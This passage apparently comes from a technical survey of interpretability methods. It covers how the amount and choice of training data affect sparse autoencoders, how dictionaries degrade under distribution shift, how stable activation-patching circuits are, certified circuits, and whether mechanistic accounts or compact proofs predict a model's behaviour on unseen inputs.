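*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even the reconstructions from the 5-million-token SAE, when substituted for the model's activations, affected the model's predictions only slightly more than the reference SAE's did. The individual latents needed many more tokens to converge. The table gives the share of latents that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's standard, for two types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

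| Training tokens | ReLU SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

A good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the same features as one trained on more data. In one pair of moderately similar latents, the small run's label was about medical topics, especially cancer, while the reference run's label was about mathematical expressions and code.

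The choice of activations mattered as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations as far apart as possible. Random selection gave better reconstructions, but the diverse selection gave latents whose labels predicted activations better in 79% of comparisons. The diverse selection favoured unusually large activations, whose average size was 29% above normal at 5 million tokens, so it no longer represented the text the model usually processes. Someone who judged the SAEs only by their labels would therefore prefer the less representative training data.

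### When the inputs change after training

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains geometrically why a dictionary gets worse on new kinds of text. Most of the variation in a model's activations lies along a limited number of directions, which span the active subspace. An SAE learns a dictionary that covers the active subspace of its training data. On other data the active subspace rotates, and the dictionary no longer lines up with it.

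They measure the mismatch by Δ, the distance between the active subspace on the new data and the r main directions of the dictionary. The extra error from using the dictionary's subspace instead of the best one lies between two multiples of Δ²:

(γ/2) Δ² ≤ extra error ≤ ((λ_max − λ_min)/2) Δ²

Here λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest average squared activations along the main axes of the new data, and γ is the drop from the last axis inside the active subspace to the first one outside it.

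For example, suppose the activations lie in a plane. On the new data they all fall on one line, with an average squared length of 1, and the dictionary covers a line at an angle θ to it. Projecting the activations onto the dictionary's line loses a fraction sin²θ of their squared length, which is nothing at 0°, half at 45° and everything at 90°. Here Δ² = 2 sin²θ and γ = λ_max − λ_min = 1, so both bounds equal the loss.

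The proposed remedy rotates the dictionary onto the new active subspace and then adjusts the directions by regression. It needs only about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new data and took under three seconds for each of the two main test models. Lim and colleagues tested it on web text from after the models' training, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to provoke false answers. On those prompts, inserting an SAE's reconstruction into GPT-2 changed the model's loss by 0.041 before the adaptation and 0.002 after. On Llama-3.1-8B, the only larger model tested, the change in loss fell only from 0.065 to 0.060.

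The geometric mismatch is only part of the problem. In one test on GPT-2, using a close relative of the SAE, rotation alone removed the mismatch completely but lowered the faithfulness score (how well the explanation reflects what the model does) from 0.74 to 0.44. The score rose to 0.96 only after the regression.

The remedy also leaves the encoder unchanged, so each latent activates on the same texts as before. Its top examples, and therefore its label, stay the same, although its direction and its effect on the model's output may have changed. A concept that had no latent of its own before the adaptation still has none.

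Other work also suggests that the dictionary is the weak part. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested SAEs on new combinations of familiar concepts. Replacing the encoder with a slower, more careful search for the right latents barely helped, because the dictionary's directions were wrong. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that ordinary training encourages shortcuts that don't carry over to new data. Its masking method made the latents more distinct but the reconstruction less accurate.

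*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that a latent's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is easy to misjudge. A latent for dogs that stays at zero on pictures of unfamiliar objects may seem precise, but it may also miss many dogs. Outside the training distribution, the reconstruction objective doesn't guarantee that a latent will activate only on its concept, or that it will activate on most examples of that concept.

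### Do wider dictionaries and more varied data help?

Kissane and colleagues suggest that very wide SAEs trained on diverse data might work across many kinds of text. A wider SAE has room for rarer concepts, and a more varied corpus contains more of them.

Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better. When Koriagin and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 16,000 to 128,000, the variance explained rose from 65% to 72%. But each doubling of the width required about twice as many different activations before the improvement levelled off. The smallest SAE needed 20 to 40 million and the largest 160 to 320 million. Extra passes over a smaller set did not make up the difference.

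Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different random seeds shared a smaller fraction of their latents as the dictionary grew, so two very wide SAEs may both reconstruct the activations well and still divide them into different features.

A third effect of width concerns a latent's failures to activate, which its label leaves out because top examples show only when it does activate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 examples that activated a latent and had a language model write ten similar texts. They call the share of these texts that also activated the latent its sensitivity.

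In an SAE with a million latents, most of those tested did well. Of 1,347 latents with very good labels, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Poor writing by the language model doesn't seem to explain these failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples.

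Only about 6% of the well-labelled latents fell into the worse group, but average sensitivity declined as SAEs got wider, across seven types of SAE. The test excluded rare latents and those that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs. We therefore learn little from the test about the rare concepts that are the main reason for making an SAE wider.

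One known cause is feature absorption. If a dictionary has one latent for mathematics and another for algebra, the SAE can use fewer active latents by leaving the general one at zero whenever the specific one is active. A reader who sees the general latent's top examples would still label it "mathematics", although it misses algebra. More data doesn't reliably solve this. In Koriagin and colleagues' tests, absorption got worse in two of the three SAE sizes as the number of different activations grew.

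There is less evidence on variety. Koriagin and colleagues repeated their experiment with mathematical text and with Python code, and found that mathematics needed about twice as many different activations. But they tested each SAE on the same kind of text it was trained on, so the results don't show whether training on a mixture would help an SAE with a third kind.

More immediately, Kissane and colleagues advise training a separate SAE on the relevant kind of data when a general one fails. Their chat SAE shows that this can work well, but the approach requires knowing in advance which inputs will matter and having enough examples of them.

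## Ablation and circuits: the choice of prompts and replacement activations

The label of a neuron or latent describes what activates it, but not how the rest of the network uses it. To study that, researchers replace the activation with another value and see how the output changes. This is called ablation. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on another prompt. Researchers patch many parts in turn to look for a circuit, a small subgraph of the network's components and connections that carries out a given task. The results depend on the choice of prompts and replacement values.

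### Three runs on one prompt

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a standard test case. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good language model continues with "Mary". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes the rule as finding all the names, removing the duplicates and outputting the rest.

Most language models consist mainly of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Suppose we want to know whether one attention head matters for a given prompt.

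1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the prompt and record how much higher it scores "Mary" than "John". Say the difference is 3.
2. **Altered run.** Run it on a similar prompt with a different answer, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and store the head's output.
3. **Patched run.** Run the original prompt again, but replace the head's output with the stored one. All later parts of the network compute as usual from the new value. Say the difference is now 1.

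The head's score is the patched result minus the clean result, 1 − 3 = −2. This is noising, which puts an altered activation into the clean run. Denoising restores one clean activation in the altered run. Researchers use noising to test whether a part is necessary and denoising to test whether it is sufficient.

The two can disagree. Suppose two heads each send a signal of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the altered run, and the output combines them as the AND and OR door models do.

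| Output | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|
| AND | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 |
| OR | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |

Under OR, noising makes both heads look irrelevant, because either is sufficient alone. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same kind of disagreement for an idealised model with many redundant parts. The two columns correspond to the two orders of joining in a Shapley calculation with a fixed baseline. Averaging over those orders hid the difference between AND and OR.

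### From scores to a circuit

Patching a head changes what every later part receives from it. Patching an edge, the connection from one part to one later part, is more precise because it changes only that later part's input, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often use for such work, has 32,491 edges when divided into heads and MLP blocks.

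A common way to find a circuit is:

1. Collect pairs of clean and altered prompts for the task, usually by filling names or nouns into a few templates.
2. Score every edge on every pair, and average each edge's scores.
3. Keep the edges with the largest averages in absolute value, and drop any that lead nowhere.
4. Run the model with all other edges fixed at their values from the altered prompt, and compare its output with the full model's.

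An alternative called ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output probabilities by less than a set threshold.

The prompt pairs correspond to the reference data in feature methods, and the patched runs correspond to the query points. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats each average score as an estimate of an expected value over a distribution of prompt pairs. That distribution includes the altered prompts, so the expected value depends on how the prompts are altered as well as on the model.

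### What to put in place of an activation

Early studies often set activations to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and *reward-lens* (2026) describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Other early studies added random noise to the prompt's embeddings. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both methods can take the model far from its usual activations.

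Mean ablation instead uses the average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the activation from another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) credits resample ablation to Chan and colleagues, who introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis about a network. The researcher writes down which property of the input each part is supposed to represent. The software replaces each part's activation with one from a random input that shares this property, or from any random input if the part is supposed to be irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

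Each kind of replacement has a counterpart among the feature methods:

| Replacement activation | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Zero | All-zero baseline |
| Average over a dataset | Mean baseline |
| From a random other input | Shuffling, as in permutation importance |
| From one matched altered prompt | A baseline chosen for this input |

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) ablates a head by giving each input in a batch of 25 the head's activation from another input in the batch, then records the change in loss. This is permutation importance with activations in place of feature values. Work on feature attribution has in turn borrowed the word "ablation". *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses the term "ablation test" for replacing input features with a baseline's values.

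Mean and resample ablation can give different results. Suppose an activation is +1 or −1 equally often and the next part of the model uses only its square. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on another input, so the square is always 1. Mean ablation replaces it with the average, 0, which never occurs as an actual activation. This changes the square from 1 to 0 and makes the activation look important.

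Both methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen dataset. If every prompt ends in "gave a drink to", a head that detects that a name should come next has nearly the same activation each time, and replacing that activation has little effect. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* treats this as an advantage, because it separates the task from general grammar. But the resulting circuit can also leave out parts that the model needs for the task.

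Ablation is only partly comparable to feature methods. Shuffling blood pressure leaves a patient's age unchanged, whereas replacing a head's output also changes the activations that later parts of the model compute from it. Later heads can compensate for the missing one, and *The Hydra Effect* is named after this. A small change in the output therefore doesn't show that the head contributed nothing in the clean run. A matched altered prompt also gives a more controlled comparison than a random patient's record, because it differs from the original only in the detail under study.

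Unrealistic combinations are harder to notice inside a network than in a dataset, where anyone can see that a record of a pregnant man is impossible. A resampled activation occurred in some run, but perhaps never together with the activations around it, and one can't tell this by looking at the values.

### Integrated gradients inside the network

Exact patching is slow. Méloux and colleagues count two runs per edge and prompt pair, so scoring all edges of GPT-2 small on 100 pairs takes about 6.5 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates each score by multiplying the change in the edge's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. It needs two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation per pair to score all edges.

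A single gradient misleads where the output has levelled off, so EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps, as integrated gradients does. For the clean prompt x, the altered prompt x′ and an edge with activation a, the score is

(a(x) − a(x′)) × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂a (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where M is the measure of the output, such as the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John". An activation is a list of numbers, so the method computes this for each entry and adds up the results. The altered prompt serves as the baseline, and the points in between again don't correspond to any text.

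This version loses completeness because it moves the input, rather than the activation, along a straight line. For example, let the activation be a = x² and the output be M = a², and let the input x rise from 0 to 1. The output changes by 1, and the exact patching score would also be 1. But the gradient of M with respect to a is 2a, which equals 2α² at x = α and averages 2/3 along the path, so EAP-IG gives a score of 2/3.

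Wu and colleagues correct this by weighting each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. Their method, CEAP, gives the right score of 1 in the example. They also prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their patching effect, while EAP-IG may not. If we add a second branch equal to 0.8x, both methods score it 0.8. EAP-IG then ranks it above the first branch, although patching the first would change the output more.

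### The same model with resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits depend on the prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, one of them tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement (SVA) and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned.

In GPT-2 small, they could patch every edge exactly. Even then, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise.

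The average can be reliable even when the spread is large. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. But the method then ranks thousands of edges and keeps those above a cutoff, so small errors can move edges near the cutoff in or out.

To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues made 100 datasets by bootstrap resampling. They drew prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, so a typical resampled dataset lacks about 37% of the original prompts. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits with 20 edges each, 14 of them shared, have an index of 14/26 = 0.54.

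The average was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.799, or about 89% of edges. They also report the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Task and model | Jaccard, resampled | Circuit error, resampled | Jaccard, paraphrased | Circuit error, paraphrased |
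|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | – |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 | – | – |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 | – | – |

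The two averages cover different cases, because there were no paraphrases for SVA. In the five cases with both figures, the average is 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for paraphrasing. It would be surprising if circuits tolerated new wording better than a new sample of the old prompts. The error for Llama on IOI also falls from 0.66 to 0.16, which resampling alone is unlikely to explain, so the two experiments may differ in other ways.

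Many of these circuits are also poor explanations. On IOI, the resampled circuits for both Llama models disagree with the full model on about two thirds of the prompts. In a separate test of different settings, most EAP-IG circuits for this task had 5 to 12 edges, so swapping one edge lowers the index considerably. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on SVA seems to come from a circuit with one edge.

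Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only one of the eight cases, GPT-2 small on SVA, meets this criterion.

### The same prompts with other replacements

The replacement activations matter too. For Llama Instruct, the circuits found using the altered prompt's activations and those found using dataset averages, with all other settings fixed, had a Jaccard index of 0.57 on Greater-Than but 0.96 on SVA. On IOI, using a separate average for each token position gave an index of 0.18. Méloux and colleagues highlight an index of only 0.086 on Greater-Than, but this comes from changing both the replacement and the way of combining scores.

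Méloux and colleagues also created altered prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, at levels from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the circuits' overlap was least consistent at a level of about 0.2. There is no reason to expect the same edges to respond to weak and strong noise, so they recommend testing a range of replacements.

The circuits still had edges in common. When the researchers varied many settings together for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 edges, and seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The researchers acknowledge that a measure that gave important edges more weight might therefore show a stable core. They also caution that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, because small samples and approximation errors can cause it as well.

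### Different edges, same computation?

Two circuits with few edges in common may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The rule is the same for any words, so the researchers could vary how common the words were in the training data without changing the task.

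They used four frequency bands and a control condition with words from all four. They drew three sets of prompts for each condition and ran ACDC on every set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differ a lot in their edges. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, but circuits from the same band reached only 0.385, so most of the difference came from drawing new prompts. The additional difference between bands was small but statistically reliable in every model.

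Bayat Makou and colleagues then found that edges specific to one condition achieved nothing by themselves. When added to the edges common to all five conditions, they raised accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four models above 70 million parameters, a core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuit. The edges common to all five were not enough in the largest model, where they recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

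Another test swapped the model's internal state at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked about equally well. This supports the view that the model handles rare and common words in the same way, and that ACDC picks different edges from among several routes that would each work.

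To check whether the tests can find real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines which rule applies. Under one rule the model copies from the prompt, and under the other it answers from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them direct ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The same procedure then found circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 between rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can thus detect when two rules depend on clearly different components, though this is weaker evidence that it can detect subtle differences in larger models.

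Circuits also transferred imperfectly between frequency bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. Even so, the common-word circuit alone would give a noticeably worse account of how the model copies rare words.

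The paper states further limits. The smallest advantage that the transfer test can reliably detect is 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The circuits consist of edges between whole components, so the model could still specialise at particular token positions or in features inside a component. A replication on SVA, which also found different edges and broad transfer, covered only some of the tests.

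A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how one tests it. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, not just the selected edges. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. The choice of discovery method may also explain part of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found. In the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits reached an accuracy of 2% to 15%, whereas ACDC circuits of the same size reached 88% to 96%.

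### New templates

Changing word frequency is a mild change because the format of the prompt stays the same. Wu and colleagues varied the format, taking 1,000 prompts for one task in several templates and finding a circuit for each prompt separately. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the circuits formed two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M used template-dependent circuits on all three tasks.

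They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in countless templates. This doesn't quite follow, since countless templates could still share a few circuits, as the two groups suggest. Low overlap alone is also weak evidence of different computations, given the Pythia experiments. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten words in the middle of their copying prompts, the new circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.54 with the old ones but still transferred at 97%.

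Wu and colleagues do describe one case where a circuit did not function as intended. When they patched it from one sentence into another to encourage plural verbs, the model favoured singular verbs instead. Systematic transfer tests across templates would show how common such failures are. Until then, naming the templates along with the task is safer.

Their results on resampling are more encouraging. They drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of about 10,000 and ran both scoring methods on each. Across the subsets, the circuits from CEAP overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG or more, so some of the instability comes from the approximation, and better methods can reduce it.

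They also examined why a circuit that works well on average can score very badly on a single prompt. They measured unfaithfulness as |1 − Q_c/Q_m|, where Q_m is how much the full model's output changes between the altered and the clean prompt, and Q_c is the same change for the circuit. If Q_m is 0.01 and Q_c is 0.21, the unfaithfulness is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. The unfaithfulness is just 0.33 when Q_m is 0.9 and Q_c is 0.6, a larger difference of 0.3. Very high values in their data mostly came from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed.

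### A guarantee for small changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and find a circuit from what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
3. Certify a component as "in" if its probability of appearing exceeds a threshold τ, and as "out" if its probability of being absent does. Abstain on all others and leave them out of the circuit.

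The theorem says that, with 99.9% confidence, the decision on a certified component stays the same for every dataset that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

For images, the default settings are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give r = 1. An edited example can affect a run only if it is not deleted, which happens 40% of the time, so one edit can lower a component's probability of appearing from 95% to 55% at worst, which is still a majority. At the same τ, a guarantee for five edits requires deleting about 89% of the examples in every run, so it needs a large dataset.

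This argument guarantees that the majority result survives an edit to the dataset, but not that the procedure would certify it again. Suppose the discovery method drops a neuron whenever one particular photo is in the dataset. Without the photo, the neuron appears in every run. After someone adds the photo, the neuron appears only in the 60% of runs that delete it, so the procedure would abstain. The guarantee also doesn't cover components on which the procedure abstained the first time, so these could enter the circuit after an edit.

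The guarantee also doesn't extend to larger changes. A bootstrap sample of 100 prompts typically omits about 37 of the originals, which is far more than one edit. The theorem doesn't cover new templates or other replacement activations, and a circuit can be stable without being faithful to the model.

Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits worked better on unfamiliar data in experiments, though the guarantee does not cover this. For language tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched EAP-IG's accuracy on familiar prompts with 38% to 75% fewer edges. The gains on images are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photos, the certified circuits reached 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model. But the test for each class used only images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would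 score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that is right on 94% of images where the model is right on 7% also does not faithfully describe what the model does with those images, even if it is a good crocodile detector.

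## Whether studying a network's internals predicts its behaviour on new inputs

A record of a model's outputs covers only the inputs that someone ran. Researchers hope that studying the model's internals will also let them predict its behaviour on other inputs. If an electrician opens the door alarm and finds a wire from the first sensor but none from the second, she knows that the second sensor's reading can't affect the alarm. She can then say what the alarm does when the first sensor reads 1 and the second reads 0, even though that input has never occurred.

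For a neural network, the same inference holds only under three conditions:

- The account is complete, so it includes every part that affects the output.
- The mechanism works in the same way on the new inputs.
- No other part of the network becomes active there and changes the result.

Familiar inputs can't establish the last condition. Suppose the alarm computes

f = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The first term equals the first reading. The second, a veto, subtracts 1 if the first sensor reads "open" and the second doesn't. At (0,0) and (1,1) the veto is 0, so removing it or replacing it with its value from another record changes nothing. Someone running an ablation study would keep only the first term and conclude that f = x1. But at (1,0) the veto cancels the first term and the output is 0, so the model is x1 AND x2.

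Anyone who reads the whole formula sees the veto. A real network has too many weights to read this way, so researchers study a simplified version, which they usually need data to build.

### Simplified copies of a bracket-matching network

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether such simplifications carry over to new inputs. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The first of its two layers seems to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the open bracket.

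An attention head finds a position by matching. Each position produces two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and the head takes most information from the positions whose keys best match the current query. Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists in the second layer:

1. Run the network on 1,000 training sequences and collect the keys and queries.
2. Find the directions along which they vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
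3. Keep only the first few directions of every key and query, and run the rest of the network as usual.
4. Compare the predictions with those of the original network.

With four directions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket structures that had appeared in training. On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Replacing each key and query with the centre of a cluster of similar ones produced the same kind of gap. The test strings with familiar structures were shorter than most training strings, so the researchers tested short and long new structures separately, and found gaps in both cases.

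The simplified keys and queries kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even. This may be enough for familiar strings, but new ones require finer distinctions. With eight directions, the simplified network still failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

Another simplification, which used no data, made the head attend only to the best-matching position instead of spreading its attention over several. This version agreed with the original on new structures, but diverged when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. At these depths, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. The original often found the right bracket but also gave some attention to wrong ones, an error that the simplification removed. Someone studying the simplified network would therefore have overestimated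 the original's accuracy on deeply nested brackets.

The researchers then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java functions. Simplifying one head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The worst case was a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the function. When a word was repeated, simplifying this head reduced agreement with the original network to 75% in Java and 61% in the other languages. Agreement was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

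Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar data when fitting the simplification might narrow some gaps, but this requires knowing which unfamiliar inputs will matter. Even then, a feature can vary little across the data and still be essential for a few inputs, so a method that keeps the largest variation will discard it. They draw a parallel with neuroscience, where early studies of the retina used bars and grids. Later work with natural scenes found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which bars and grids would not have revealed.

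### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) use a less demanding standard than matching a network's predictions one by one. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, they try to predict only which of two rules a network will follow on inputs where the rules disagree.

Researchers trained 270 small Transformers to decide whether a string of round brackets is valid. In the training data, valid strings were properly nested, and invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in the training data. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each bracket in an invalid order, so a network that counts accepts them, while one that checks nesting rejects them. The networks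 differed widely on these strings, depending on their number of layers, training settings and random seed.

Researchers can examine each head's attention on familiar strings before looking at the test strings. A position violates nesting if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if its attention separates violating from non-violating positions in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the test strings. The absence of a hierarchical head is less informative, because only 68% of the networks that rejected most test strings had one.

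The researchers also checked the prediction on networks they had not used to develop it. The table gives the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other network, so 0.5 is chance. "New settings" means that the test networks had a combination of depth and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) that none of the other networks had.

| Predictor | Random split of networks | New settings |
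|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already tested networks with the same settings, the settings predict the rule better than the internals do. The attention patterns are useful when the settings are new, which is the harder and more realistic case.

A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. To make a question from "The dog that can bark will sleep", a hierarchical model moves the main auxiliary, "will", to the front, while a linear one moves the first auxiliary, "can". Both rules gave the same answer on the training sentences. The presence of a head that attended to the main auxiliary predicted the hierarchical rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Since 59 models had such a head, these figures imply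 that about 53 of the 79 followed the hierarchical rule. Always guessing "hierarchical" would therefore be right for 67% of the models, compared with about 72% for a guess based on the head. The head is still somewhat informative, since about 45 of the 59 models with it were hierarchical, as were only about 8 of the 20 without it.

### A useful sign that is not the cause

A hierarchical head might predict nesting because it carries out the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket networks attend equally to all earlier positions. Some hierarchical heads always attend more to violations, and networks with these heads became worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Others attend to violations or avoid them, depending on whether the last bracket is itself a violation. Networks with these heads became better at rejecting badly nested strings, so the heads had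 been hindering the behaviour they predicted. In the question models, ablating the predictive heads changed the results by less than one percentage point.

A doctor can likewise use a fever to predict an infection without believing the fever caused it. Li and colleagues defend this kind of prediction as a goal in its own right. It works for a population of similar networks, where researchers can test some of the networks on the new inputs to confirm that the sign is reliable. A developer with a single large model has no such population. The method also required two clear candidate rules, which the task's designers had built in.

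The experiments also show that a mechanism found on familiar inputs can fail to extend to new ones. A quarter of the heads that switched their attention according to the last bracket consistently attended to violations on the new strings instead. Ablating attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A part that seems dispensable on the inputs used in a circuit study may therefore be essential on other inputs.

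Some networks had a real counterpart to the alarm's veto. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 classified the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this shortcut for strings like those in training, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. The researchers suspect the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they trained on.

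Causal tests can still help with prediction, but they don't replace tests on new inputs. Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which features with a causal role on familiar data predicted errors in simulated new situations better than other features did.

### Proving a bound on accuracy

One can try to prove that a mechanism works instead of testing it on more inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer Transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to try them all. The researchers wanted a much shorter calculation that still guarantees a minimum accuracy over all of them.

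The weights show how the models work. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. One of the proofs uses the model's structure as follows:

1. Consider only simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers.
2. Prove that if the model is right on the simple sequences made from a longer list of different numbers, it is right on that list too.
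3. Run the calculation for the simple sequences, assuming the least favourable order of the numbers.
4. Count every sequence that this covers as correct and all others as errors.

Other proofs do not even check every simple sequence. They use more of the mechanism and assume the worst case for whatever it leaves unexplained.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average over models) | Calculations needed |
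|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check simple sequences | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same without one refinement | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

Checking simple sequences takes about four million times fewer calculations than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points. The guarantee covers inputs that were absent from training and still holds if the interpretation is wrong, although the bound is then weak. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations from any source.

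A bound on average accuracy can miss a rare failure. A guarantee of 95.31% leaves up to 787,000 sequences on which the model could be wrong. Only 64 sequences consist of four equal numbers, so the average would barely change if the model got all of them wrong. Someone who cares only about those sequences would have to check whether the proof covers them.

The proofs also weaken quickly as a model grows. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each shift an output by up to 0.1 in either direction. In practice the shifts largely cancel, but unless a proof establishes this, its bound must allow for a total shift of 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one layer. When they approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

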